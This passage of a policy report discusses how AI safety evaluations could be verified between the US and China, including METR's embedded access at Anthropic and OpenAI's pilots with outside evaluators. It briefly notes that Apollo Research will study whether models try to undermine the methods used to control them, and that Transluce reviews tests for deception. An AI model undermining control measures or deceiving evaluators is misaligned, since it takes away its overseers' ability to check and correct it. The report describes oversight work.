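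Shared testing methods would be easier to arrange. Government institutes could agree on how to measure whether a model can help with cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons, and each could then test its own country's models. If China reported a result, American officials would know how to interpret it. But they would still have to trust Beijing's claim that it had tested its most capable model, and the results would not cover secret models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which several governments launched in November 2024 to develop such methods, did not include China.

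Joint tests of the leading American models are much less likely. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and gave a limited group access so that its members could protect themselves. By July the group had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. They advise leaving the subject off the agenda.

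### Evaluators inside the companies

American AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work much more closely. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, such as details of its computing power and training, and that the evaluators would study that information and publish their conclusions.

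This arrangement resembles Coe and Vaynman's proposal for rival states, in which an outside monitor would learn a country's secrets but report only whether it was complying. It also shows how much such a monitor might have to leave out. In November METR published its findings on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on anything hidden, a rule that states could copy. But a reader in Beijing would have to trust an American organisation about evidence that an American company had withheld, partly to keep it from competitors such as China's.

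OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. METR (2026) disclosed that as late as June 2026 it needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff for what it published about one of the company's models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the group may publicly explain the limits of its work. Another, Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of assessors,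 but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

Competitors can accept the same evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But all four are American companies under the same laws, and any of them could have refused. Evaluators for the United States and China would probably have to come from a third country or in equal numbers from both, and both governments would have to guarantee their access.

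The evaluators' instructions would have to change too. Today they mostly examine whether a company's models might misbehave, not whether an army is using them. They work on the models and records that their hosts agree to show them and do not search for other sites, so they would not know what was happening inside an undeclared data centre. Neither government receives their confidential findings about the other country's companies.
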